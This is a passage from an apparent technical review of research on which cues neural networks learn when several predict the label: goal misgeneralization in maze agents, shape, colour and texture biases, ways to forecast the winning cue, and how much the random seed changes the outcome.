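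Chance in the test levels can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because each score comes from 1,000 levels. Fitting a straight line may explain part of it, because the simple version of the account predicts a relationship that rises and then levels off. An agent that uses only the red channel should be indifferent between the gem and the red line, an agent that uses both channels equally should already favour the gem, and an agent that uses only the green channel can hardly favour it much more. If the relationship rose steadily to the midpoint and then stayed flat, and the agents were spread evenly along the range, a straight line would have an R² of 0.80 even if channel use fully determined the agents' preferences. That is still well above the observed 0.56.

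At least one agent seems to have used shape. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Its first preference suggests reliance on the green channel, but an agent that relied on that channel alone could not detect the red line and would go to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned to detect the shape of a line and also had a weaker preference for green.

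Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization because the line is visible only in the red channel, which left the agents no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents went to each. The researchers write that they don't know how to explain this.

The yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in the red channel and differ there only in shape. The line is also bright in the green channel, which the agents had never needed to find their goal. An agent that had learned the shape should choose the line, and one that had learned only to look for red light should be indifferent. A clear preference for the red gem needs a further explanation, such as an aversion to green.

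The other tests of these agents give some support to that idea. When the choice was between a red line and a blue or green one, some agents reached the red line on more than 80% of the levels. An agent that was merely indifferent to the other line should reach the red one on no more than 80%, since it would step on the other line by accident a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents were avoiding the blue and green lines, perhaps because they perceived them as walls. If a yellow line looks partly like a goal and partly like a wall, the split might reflect how strongly each agent reacted to the two signals. If so, the agents that chose the red gem over the yellow line should also have avoided green lines most.

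Agent-1983, also from this group, fits neither idea. It slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and it navigated capably to a blue line when the alternative was a green one. It had never been rewarded in training for approaching anything blue.

### 512 agents and a white line

White is bright in all three channels, so an agent can learn to find a white line in more ways than a yellow one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They then searched for unusual agents using clustering, outlier detection and sorting. The table lists some of these agents, and its last column compares each with the channel account.

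| Agent | What it did | Fit with the channel account |
|---|---|---|
| 56 and 3824 | Did not prefer a white line to a yellow one | Good: the two lines are identical without the blue channel |
| 1278 | Strongly preferred the blue line and failed when the choice was between red and green lines | Good: an agent that uses only blue can't see either line |
| 410 | Strongly preferred the blue line but coped with red and green lines | Good, if it relied mainly on blue and could fall back on the others |
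| 2505 | Had no colour preference and navigated well in every test | Unclear: it may have used shape, or treated any bright channel as enough |
| 2875 | Did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, and strongly favoured purple lines | Partial: it may have needed light in two channels |
| 9510 | Lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines | Poor: both lines matched its training goal exactly |
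| 439 | Strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, while navigating well | Partial: the gem is brighter, but other agents had the same option |

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents to combine a strong preference for the white gem with good navigation. This is surprising if agents generally favour colour, because the gem has exactly the colour of the white training goal, while the yellow line matches the goal's shape but lacks one of its three colour channels.

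Any search through thousands of measurements will turn up some extreme ones, so some of these agents might look less unusual on new levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek themselves attribute one case to chance, that of Agent-6406, which preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but only by a few percentage points. The larger differences are much too big to be this kind of noise. An agent that takes about 4 steps in one test and does worse than random movement in another has learned to find its goal differently from the other agents.

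### Whether colour competes with shape here

The training goal, a yellow line, had at least three perfectly predictive cues: light in the red channel, light in the green channel, and the shape of a line. The yellow gem has both colour cues, while the red line has the red cue and the shape. Because both objects have the red cue, the choice between them tests the green channel against the line shape. Replacing the red line with a green one tests the red channel against the line shape. Neither test makes an agent choose between the goal's whole colour and its shape, although the choice between the yellow gem and the red line looks that way to a person.

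Testing a blue line against the yellow gem comes closer to setting shape against colour, because the blue line has the goal's shape but shares none of its colour channels. But an agent that looks for bright spots in red or green can't see a blue line on a black background, so it will go to the gem whether or not it would use shape to choose between objects it could see. To measure an agent's use of shape, both objects have to be visible in the channels the agent uses, and those channels can differ between seeds. A yellow line against a yellow gem would give the cleanest measure of how much shape influences the agent, because the two differ only in shape, but it wouldn't set shape against colour.

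The channel account is compatible with Hill and colleagues' explanation that agents favour colour because they receive it directly as pixel values, since reading one channel is the simplest way to use colour. But it describes the learned goal as "go to bright spots in the green channel" rather than "go to yellow things". Only the green-channel goal leads an agent trained on yellow to ignore a red line but pursue a green one.

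Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude only that the colour encoding explains part of the behaviour. They acknowledge that their simplified mazes may not be varied enough for agents to learn general concepts like colour or shape. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between the two.

### How many channels a cue occupies

If a cue is easier to use because it occupies more of the input, changing the number of channels that carry it should change what an agent pursues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests this in another generated maze, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. In most training levels the cheese lies on a dish, so an agent that looks for dishes does just as well, but in a small share of levels the two are apart. The agent receives a 15 × 15 grid of yes-or-no values in several channels, some of which mark the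 walls and objects, instead of a picture.

The cheese and the dish differ in this game only in the reward and in the number of channels that mark each one. When the dish had a single channel, like the cheese, agents were fairly good at going to the cheese even if very few training levels separated the two. Adding channels for the dish made agents trained in the standard way much more likely to follow it. In the paper's main experiments, which used six channels for the dish and one for the cheese, agents reliably went to the cheese once about 1% of the training levels separated the two objects. At 0.1%, they learned to do so only gradually, after more than 200 million steps. With still fewer separating levels, they did not learn to do so even after 1.5 billion steps of standard training.

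This is the same kind of manipulation as amplifying a cue in the artificial vectors of Hermann and colleagues. Copying a cue into six channels multiplies its length by the square root of 6, or about 2.4, far less than the 32-fold and 64-fold ratios in their experiments. The mouse experiment has an advantage over the yellow-line experiment because the researchers changed only the number of channels, not the objects, mazes or reward. It supports the idea that two channels of yellow could outweigh one feature of shape, although it contains no shapes.

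### Crosses, diamonds and single-channel colours

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem with yellow by using black and three colours that each occupy one channel (red, blue and green). Their mazes have 8 × 8 squares, each 16 pixels wide, which keeps the shapes recognisable to the agent. They trained 12 agents, one for every combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). Each agent's goal always had the same colour and shape, so the two cues were fully confounded.

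They then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour, green, and two new shapes. Each pair appeared in 100 episodes. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each object, as in chess. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent prefers one object to the other. Across all the agents in the study, scores based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences among objects they had never seen in training were therefore fairly consistent.

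Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents trained on black goals chose by shape, which makes sense because the walls were also black, so the agents couldn't pick out the goal by colour.

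Brown and Young summarise these differences in a model where an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level and then stops. How the increase divides between colour and shape depends on a table of numbers, M. They fitted M to the choices of 298 agents, including many that trained on two goals in succession or with a distracting object in the maze. The entry for a feature with itself measures how readily that feature gains value. It is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The entries for pairs of different features describe how training on one affects the value of the other.

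For an agent that starts from zero and trains to completion on a goal with colour c and shape s, the model gives feature j the value

(M_jc + M_js) / (M_cc + 2M_cs + M_ss)

in units in which the goal itself is worth 1. For the red cross, the entry for red with cross is −0.4, so red gets (4.5 − 0.4) / 12.6 = 0.33 and the cross gets 0.67. The next table applies the same calculation to other training histories. In its last row, the second stage starts from the values that the first one left behind.

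| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The first two rows reproduce the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent. The last row shows why the order of training matters. When the agent moves on to the red cross, red already has a high value, so the goal's value needs only a small increase to reach the fixed level, and the cross gets only part of that increase. Brown and Young observed the same pattern. An agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. They also found that preferences from the first stage usually survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

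The values in the table come from a model fitted to the same agents, so some of the agreement is expected. In a stricter test, a version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. The average divergence between its predictions and the observed choices was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a model that assigned equal probability to every outcome.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and argue that the many combinations of colours, shapes and stages partly make up for this. That may be true of the average advantage of shape over colour, but the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond compares only two agents. In the simplified yellow-line mazes, agents that differed only in their seed chose just as differently between the same two objects. The seeds could therefore explain some of the difference between the cross and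 the diamond, and training each of the 12 agents with a few dozen seeds would show how much.

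## What forecasts the winning cue

Brown and Young's agents preferred crosses to red objects but red objects to diamonds, so a rule like "shape beats colour" couldn't have forecast both preferences. A forecast must be based on a measurement of the particular cues. The table compares how well six such measurements predicted the winning cue.

| Measure | When researchers obtained it | Cue pairs | How often it was right |
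|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability from an untrained network | Before training, but published with the outcome | 2 pairs of image cues and 1 pair of bit cues (Hermann and Lampinen) | Both image pairs, in two architectures; the bit pair only when the easy cue was reliable enough |
| Amplification or pixel footprint | Chosen before training | 1 pair in vectors and 1 in images (Hermann and colleagues), and 1 in a maze | Right direction in all 3, except in linear networks; wrong when one pixel beat a photograph |
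| Description length | From each cue alone, apart from the contest | 20 (Lovering and colleagues), 10 (Cruz and colleagues) and 2 (Marty and colleagues) | Given as correlations: 0.57 to 0.83 for four transformers and 0.14 for an LSTM; positive; 0.976 for the switching point |
| Estimated Kolmogorov complexity | Presented after the preferences, to explain them | 6, from 4 cues (Scimeca and colleagues) | All 6, but the pairs aren't independent |
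| Speed of learning each cue alone | From separate networks | 1 (Wolnitza and Dellen) | Right when both cues were perfect; depended on depth when the easy one was not |
| Predictivity | From the data, before training | Every pair with unequal cues | No forecast for fully confounded sets; otherwise right with plenty of data and often wrong with little |

Few of these were forecasts in the strict sense. Cruz and colleagues came closest, because Lovering and colleagues had already defined the measure and stated the hypothesis. But their feature pairs covered a wide range of relative extractability. The winner between an initial hyphen and an even number of spaces is easy to guess, and a correlation that includes such extreme pairs is little evidence about pairs whose relative extractability is near 1.

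Footprint predicts the winning cue best when the cues are of the same kind, such as two coloured shapes. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar result from Wolff and Wolff (2022), whose networks classified images with two conflicting objects by the larger one. Footprint can fail badly when the cues are of different kinds, as when a network learned to use the single recoloured pixel instead of the photograph around it. It also can't rank the Trifeature cues, because an object's colour, shape and texture all cover the same pixels.

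### Speed of learning

Description length, the number of training epochs and the size of the smallest network that can learn a cue all depend partly on how easily training finds a solution. Paren notes that researchers have no agreed definition of "simple", and these methods measure related aspects of it. Agreement among the three is therefore not three independent confirmations.

How quickly a network learned each cue alone correctly predicted the winning cue in the one direct test, Wolnitza and Dellen's cue-conflict experiment with a scatter of pixels and small symbols. Feinman and Lake's network learned colour sooner than shape, and colour won the cue-conflict tests on Trifeature and DSprites. Those tests used other networks and images, so this is only indirect support.

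One result goes against the idea that networks favour the cue they learn faster on its own. Networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained to report colour, texture and shape together learned texture before shape, but the Trifeature networks favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label. This doesn't clearly refute the idea, because learning three cues together differs from learning each one alone. A proper test would measure how quickly networks learn shape and texture separately on the Trifeature images.

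Description length can also measure the outcome of a contest, but this isn't a forecast because it requires training on the ambiguous data. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) trains a network on ambiguous examples, then compares two candidate rules by encoding the held-out answers that each rule would give. If all the held-out answers form a single block, the code length is just the trained network's error on them, as in an ordinary conflict test. With smaller blocks, the network learns from some of the held-out answers before encoding the rest, so the length also reflects how quickly it picks up each rule.

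### Measures tested on the same networks

Lovering and colleagues compared probe accuracy with description length in the same language models, and only description length correlated with which feature the models used. But the best formula varied by model. For BERT, the difference between the two features' description lengths did better than their ratio, while for T5 the target feature's description length alone did best. Picking the formula after seeing the results would overstate how well description length forecasts the winning cue.

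On DSprites, Scimeca and colleagues compared estimated complexity with two properties of the loss surface, basin size and curvature. Complexity matched the networks' order of preference for the cues, basin size swapped two of them, and curvature correctly identified the least preferred one. The researchers did not estimate complexity for faces, but the loss surface there was slightly flatter around the solution for ethnicity, the most preferred cue, than around the solution for age, the least preferred. Curvature therefore ordered those two cues correctly, but it misplaced gender.

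Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether a network's sensitivity before training or the simplicity of the rule better forecasts which cue the network learns. When the two forecasts disagreed about a pattern hidden in a noise channel, the forecast based on sensitivity was correct, but the researchers had tuned the noise to produce such cases.

Which cue wins can also depend on the network. Teney and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and varied a scaling factor. With several activation functions, increasing this factor makes an untrained network compute more complex functions. The networks learned the colour more easily when the factor was small and the digit more easily when it was intermediate. When it was large, their accuracy on the digit fell again. A measure computed only from the images, such as pixel footprint, would give the same forecast in all three cases.

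It is less clear how much the choice of complexity measure matters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that different measures correlate well on simple functions of bits, but that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet compared them on popular image datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Measuring a cue after training can be misleading. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied probes and description length to language models trained to avoid known shortcuts, such as word overlap. This training made the shortcuts easier to extract. A cue with a short description length in a trained model may therefore be one the model was trained not to rely on.

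Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, tested a forecast based on a proxy, essentially how well a model predicts held-out sequences. Li pretrained small transformers on two artificial sets of token sequences. Set A had a very regular background and a rare, noisy signal for a later task, while set B had a less regular background and a frequent, clean signal. The models from set A scored better on the proxy with all three seeds. Li then trained a probe on the frozen models to do the task and tested it on sequences with altered backgrounds. The models from set B were more accurate with two seeds, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and slightly less accurate with the third. When the task signal was equally strong in both sets, A's lead on the proxy was about as large, but B's average accuracy advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

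Li's result applies to cue conflict only by analogy, because Li compared two datasets rather than two cues that predict the same label. The proxy added up all the regularity in a dataset, whereas description length in the experiments above is specific to one cue. The result is a stronger reason to doubt measures that ignore the label, such as a cue's share of the pixel variance. Colour can account for most of the variance in a set of images without predicting their labels.

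### Why the orderings disagree

Networks trained on Trifeature images favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. ImageNet-trained networks favoured shape over colour in the one-shot tests of Ritter and colleagues, and texture over shape on the images of Geirhos and colleagues. Together, the ImageNet results reverse the Trifeature order, with texture first and colour last, though no single ImageNet test included all three cues.

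Pretraining best explains the reversal of colour and shape. The Trifeature networks started from random weights, while Ritter and colleagues tested features that Inception had learned from ImageNet labels, which depend more on shape than colour. Lim and colleagues isolated this effect with their dogs and cats, where the same architecture relied less on fur colour and more on the animal when it started from ImageNet weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description a network still needs to learn for a complex cue, so the network can switch to that cue with less data.

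Pretraining doesn't make networks favour shape in general, though. When Malhotra and colleagues taught a pretrained ResNet-50 new categories, it relied on the figure's colour rather than the arrangement of its bars. Recognising the outline of a fork or a dog helps a network predict ImageNet labels, but learning arrangements of coloured bars helps little.

The experiments differ in several ways at once, any of which might have caused the reversal of shape and texture. One is what counts as texture. Trifeature textures are separate from colour and confined to the object, but Burgert and colleagues objected that the textures in Geirhos and colleagues' images carry other cues and fill the background. The networks tested on those images may therefore have been choosing between shape and several other cues combined.

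Augmentation also differed. Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop their images, while standard ImageNet training does. Hermann and colleagues reversed the winning cue in a ResNet-50, with the same architecture and photographs, by changing the cropping, the other image alterations and the length of training. However, cropping makes the outline a less reliable cue during training, so this explanation partly overlaps with unequal predictivity.

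Hermann and colleagues found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a lower texture bias. If networks used texture only because it predicts ImageNet labels better than shape does, more accurate networks should use it at least as much as less accurate ones. The finding suggests that weaker networks overuse texture because it is easy to learn, although better architectures differ in other ways too.

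The conflict over colour and shape is therefore mostly resolved, but the conflict over shape and texture remains open. Training networks on Trifeature images with random crops, and then with textures that also fill the background, would test whether either change reverses the preference for shape.

### Making a forecast before training

An experimenter who wants to know which cue a network will use could proceed as follows:

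1. List the candidate cues. For each one, make a version of the training data in which only that cue goes with the label and the others vary at random.
2. Compute each cue's predictivity in the real training set, including how often the cues disagree.
3. Take the network exactly as it will start training, with the same initial or pretrained weights, augmentation and optimiser. Train copies on each cue alone with increasing amounts of data and several seeds, and calculate the description lengths.
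4. Calculate how many examples the network needs before the more reliable cue becomes the cheaper one, and compare this with the size of the training set.
5. Write down the forecast, train on the real data with many seeds, and score each network on conflict items.

This example of step 4 applies the formula of Marty and colleagues to BERT's description lengths from Lovering and colleagues. The calculation appears in neither paper. Subject–verb agreement took 181 bits and the competing cue, the presence of particular words, took 12, a difference of 169. If 10% of the 2,000 training sentences contain the word cue without correct agreement, the word cue appears in 55% of all sentences and is wrong in 18% of those. Correcting its errors takes an average of 0.38 bits per sentence, so agreement gives the shorter total description after 169/0.38, or about 450 sentences.

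| Share of separating sentences | Bits saved per sentence by using agreement | Sentences needed | Forecast for 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough | Word cue |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | About 16,000 | Word cue |
| 1% | 0.071 | About 2,400 | Word cue, narrowly |
| 5% | 0.24 | About 710 | Agreement |
| 10% | 0.38 | About 450 | Agreement |

The figures are rough because the two groups define description length slightly differently. But combining the two separate measures gives a testable forecast that BERT should switch cues when the share is somewhere between 1% and 5%.

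The forecast is least reliable near the switching point. Marty and colleagues found that networks shift gradually from one cue to the other, while the formula predicts a sudden change. The formula also assumes that each cue works separately, so it doesn't cover a network that combines several partly reliable cues.

Forecasting can also require too much compute, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network. For this reason, Marty and colleagues used only small feed-forward networks and simple images. A forecast can take more compute than the cue-conflict experiment itself, so forecasting makes most sense when conflict items are hard to construct, or when measurements on a small model can stand in for those on a large one. Cruz and colleagues did this with two sizes of GPT-2 and got similar results, but the models were closely related.

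The procedure can't forecast that an unlisted cue will win. If every listed cue scores low on the conflict items, the network may be using an unlisted one, but these scores are available only after training, and a network that combines the listed cues could also produce them.

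## When the random seed decides

Networks with the same architecture and training data can learn to use different cues when their random seeds differ, so even if a researcher correctly predicts which cue is more likely, a particular network may use the other one. How often the seed changed the cue varied greatly between experiments.

| Experiment | Networks | What the seed changed | How much the winner varied |
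|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, scale, shape or orientation (Scimeca and colleagues) | 10 per architecture | Initial weights | Colour always far ahead, with little spread |
| Shape or colour in one-shot word learning (Ritter and colleagues) | 15 | The seed as a whole | Shape bias of 0.63 on laboratory objects, standard deviation 0.05 |
| First or main auxiliary, in one recurrent architecture | 100 | The seed as a whole | Main auxiliary chosen in 17% to 90% of questions |
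| Word overlap or syntax in BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | Classifier's initial weights and order of examples | 0% to 66% correct on swapped subjects and objects |
| Red or green line (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | 100 | Initial weights and training mazes | Roughly even split |

The spread in one-shot word learning may not reflect any general difference between networks, since noise from the small number of test items could account for it.

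### Cues that are nearly tied

A natural explanation is that the seed decides when two cues are nearly tied in availability, and hardly matters when one is far easier. The toy network from the introduction shows how this could work. Suppose it receives the colour c and an amplified shape a × s, and training with squared error stops when the score on the training images reaches 1. Each training step changes the shape weight a times as much as the colour weight. If the random starting weights are u₁ for colour and u₂ for shape, the score on a red square after training is

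score = 2a(a × u₁ − u₂) / (1 + a²) − (a² − 1) / (a² + 1)

The network follows colour if the score is positive and shape if it is negative. The first term comes from the seed, and the second is a steady pull towards shape that is zero when a = 1 and grows with a. The table assumes starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. None of the papers contains this calculation.

| Amplification of shape, a | Share of seeds that follow shape | Chance that ten seeds all follow the same cue |
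|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | 74% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 88% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

The seed's influence therefore fades gradually as the gap between the cues widens. The size of the starting weights determines how close the cues must be for the seed to matter much. With weights a tenth as large, shape wins 99.96% of the time at an amplification of only 1.05.

Several results fit this account. Shah and colleagues' networks used the linear cue when it competed with 49 five-slab cues, but when all 50 cues were five-slabs, networks with different starting weights learned different cues. In the mazes with black backgrounds, a yellow line has identical values in the red and green channels, and the agents split between a red line and a green one. In the card-sorting test, by contrast, colour was so much easier than the other cues that the networks favoured it with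 all ten seeds.

The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line are evidence against the idea that an even split comes from a tie between channels. The red line is visible in only one channel, so there was no such tie, yet the agents still split evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The split could come from a tie between some other pair of signals, such as attraction to red and aversion to green, but the hypothesis can't be proven wrong if any even split is taken as proof of a hidden tie.

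BERT is harder to classify. Lovering and colleagues proposed that syntax is harder to extract than word overlap, so the two cues are probably not equally available. But the training pairs include exceptions to the overlap rule, which makes syntax the more reliable cue, and this may roughly cancel overlap's advantage in availability. To cover BERT, the hypothesis would have to be about the balance between availability and predictivity.

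A tie between two cues doesn't explain the variation within BERT's results. In one group of test items from McCoy and colleagues' data, the model must decide whether "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" implies that the senators ran. Accuracy on this group ranged from 14% to 70% across the 100 runs. Another group also contains sentences with "unless" but tests the main clause, and no run scored above 3% on it. Whether the seed matters therefore depends on the test items as well as the cues.

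McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract the network equally, which makes the choice between them essentially arbitrary. They inferred this equal attraction from the variation between runs that it is meant to explain, so it needs independent evidence. They propose making runs more alike by using models with stronger built-in preferences or training sets that cover more linguistic constructions.

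Nobody designed any of these experiments to test the near-tie hypothesis, but Hermann and colleagues' images of a circle and a square would suit such a test. Researchers could enlarge the circle in small steps, train 100 networks at each size, and count how many followed each shape. The hypothesis predicts that the counts would change gradually with the circle's size, and that the seeds would be most divided where the average bias is zero. The test needs results for each seed, because an average would hide the split.

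### What the seed changes

The random seed can set the initial weights, the order and grouping of the examples, the random alterations to images and, for agents, the training levels. In the maze experiments it changed both the initial weights and the levels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not separate their effects. On black backgrounds the levels differed only in layout, which gives no obvious advantage to red or green, so the initial weights are the more likely cause of the split between the two lines. Retraining the agents on fixed levels with new initial weights, and then on new levels with the same initial weights, would show which caused the split.

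Studies of ordinary image classification have varied one source of randomness at a time. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, summarises four of these studies, whose results disagree. They mostly measure churn, the share of test items for which two trained networks predict different classes.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues, 2019 | With a learning rate below the best one, initial weights mattered more than data order |
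| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021 | Fixing the initial weights reduced churn; fixing the data order did not |
| Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021 | Data order mattered more than initial weights |
| Summers and Dinneen, 2021 | Changing a single bit of the starting weights caused as much churn as a completely new run |

The last result may help explain why the others conflict. If training magnifies even the smallest difference, each source of randomness can produce most of the variation by itself, and holding one fixed removes little. Jordan replicated the single-bit result but found that it depends on the length of training. These studies used ordinary test images, and nobody has shown that one bit can change which of two cues a network follows.

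Even within a single run, the feature a network prefers can depend on when training happens to stop, as with Inception's fluctuating shape bias and the unstable transformers trained on questions. Testing several late checkpoints of each run would show whether the preference is stable, and it requires no further training.

### Luck on the test items

A difference between two runs may disappear on new test items. Jordan developed a way to separate this kind of luck from real differences. For each of n test items, he recorded the share εᵢ of runs that got it wrong. He then subtracted the variance that independent chance on each item would produce, the same noise that could account for the spread in Inception's shape bias. What remains points to real differences between the networks:

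real variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / n²]

The averages that Ritter and colleagues published give only an upper limit on the subtracted term. Jordan trained 60,000 small convolutional networks at each of several training lengths, and so could estimate every εᵢ. The table gives standard deviations of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Length of training | Observed | Expected from item noise | Estimated real difference |
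|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

Fully trained networks were almost equally good, and seeds that did better on one half of the test set had no advantage on the other half. This held only when the test images resembled the training images. Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the standard validation photographs and 0.257 on a set of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, a group of 50 runs would typically contain two that differed by more than a point. He found a similar increase on other test sets that differed from the training data, and writes that the reason is unknown.

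Conflict items are an extreme case of such a shift, since a fully confounded training set has no examples like them. Jordan's result is one reason to take the variation in the BERT runs seriously, although accuracy on sketches doesn't show which cue a network uses. On ordinary sentence pairs, any two of those runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

### Larger systems

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training domain. A fully confounded training set is the clearest example, but they found the same problem in ordinary datasets, not only in small or artificial tasks.

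D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 30 copies of BiT, a larger image classifier, then ran what they call stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. Copies of the same model scored nearly the same on the ordinary test but diverged on the stress tests. For language, they pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which let them separate the effect of chance in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues could not do this with their 100 BERT runs, which all started from the same pretrained weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for one trained copy but fail for a copy trained from another seed. The same caution applies to a shape bias measured on one trained ResNet-50.

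D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the world. If a background predicts the label better than the bird does, good training will favour the background from every seed. Under underspecification, the training data don't determine which feature the network uses, so another run may give a different result. Training with more seeds therefore won't help when every network prefers colour, but it may produce a better network when the networks split between the red and green channels, provided that someone can test which network is better.

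More recent work has repeated the pretraining of language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Average accuracy was largely stable, but the models agreed less on individual answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

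κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree by chance on 25% of the questions, so a κ of 0.5 would mean they agree on 62.5%.

Only two of the 50 runs had unusual final accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in training error. Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from small or poor tests rather than real differences in bias.

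Differences between seeds may narrow as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Agreement was better on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words, so high average agreement can hide disagreement about unusual cases.

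*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tests whether language models learn more efficiently if they first train on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Across three runs of each set-up, using models with 154 million weights, some set-ups helped in one run and did harm in another. A single run of one of these set-ups could therefore have supported either conclusion.

None of these studies trained large models on two perfectly confounded cues and counted how many relied on each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible for frontier models, so it remains an open question whether the most capable systems would also follow different cues if retrained.

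### What five or ten seeds can show

Suppose that one run in 500 behaves in some odd way. The chance that n independent runs include at least one such case is

1 − (499/500)ⁿ

The last column of the table gives the highest rate of a behaviour that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with none of n runs showing it. This rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 behaviour | Highest rate compatible with seeing none |
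|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% |
| 512 | 64% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 0.2% |

Ten runs that all follow colour are good evidence that most runs will, because an evenly split population would produce ten matching runs only about once in 500 attempts. But by themselves, the ten card-sorting runs of one architecture can't rule out that up to a quarter of runs follow another cue. In a later experiment, all 100 networks followed colour, which lowers that limit to about 3%.

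Comparisons between conditions need more runs than most experiments have. Suppose two identical architectures are each equally likely to learn shape or the competing feature on any run. In ten runs each, the number that learn shape will differ by four or more about 12% of the time, so a result of three for one architecture and seven for another is weak evidence that the architectures differ. Estimates of the spread between runs are also imprecise. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

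Rates based on a single case are just as uncertain. One case in 512, such as Agent-439's preference for the white gem, is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of one in 500, which matches their sample but is a very rough estimate of the true rate.

These odds apply to a behaviour that researchers specify in advance. If networks can be odd in 50 unrelated ways, each appearing in 1 in 500 runs, about 10% of runs will be odd in some way, and a set of ten runs will include at least one odd run 63% of the time. Researchers will notice an oddity only if they run the test that reveals it, which for Agent-439 means offering it a white gem.

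Sometimes only a few training runs produce the intended behaviour. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that requires combining lookup tables. Most networks failed to combine the tables in new ways, but a few succeeded. Someone who trained only ten would probably have concluded that the architecture couldn't learn the general rule.
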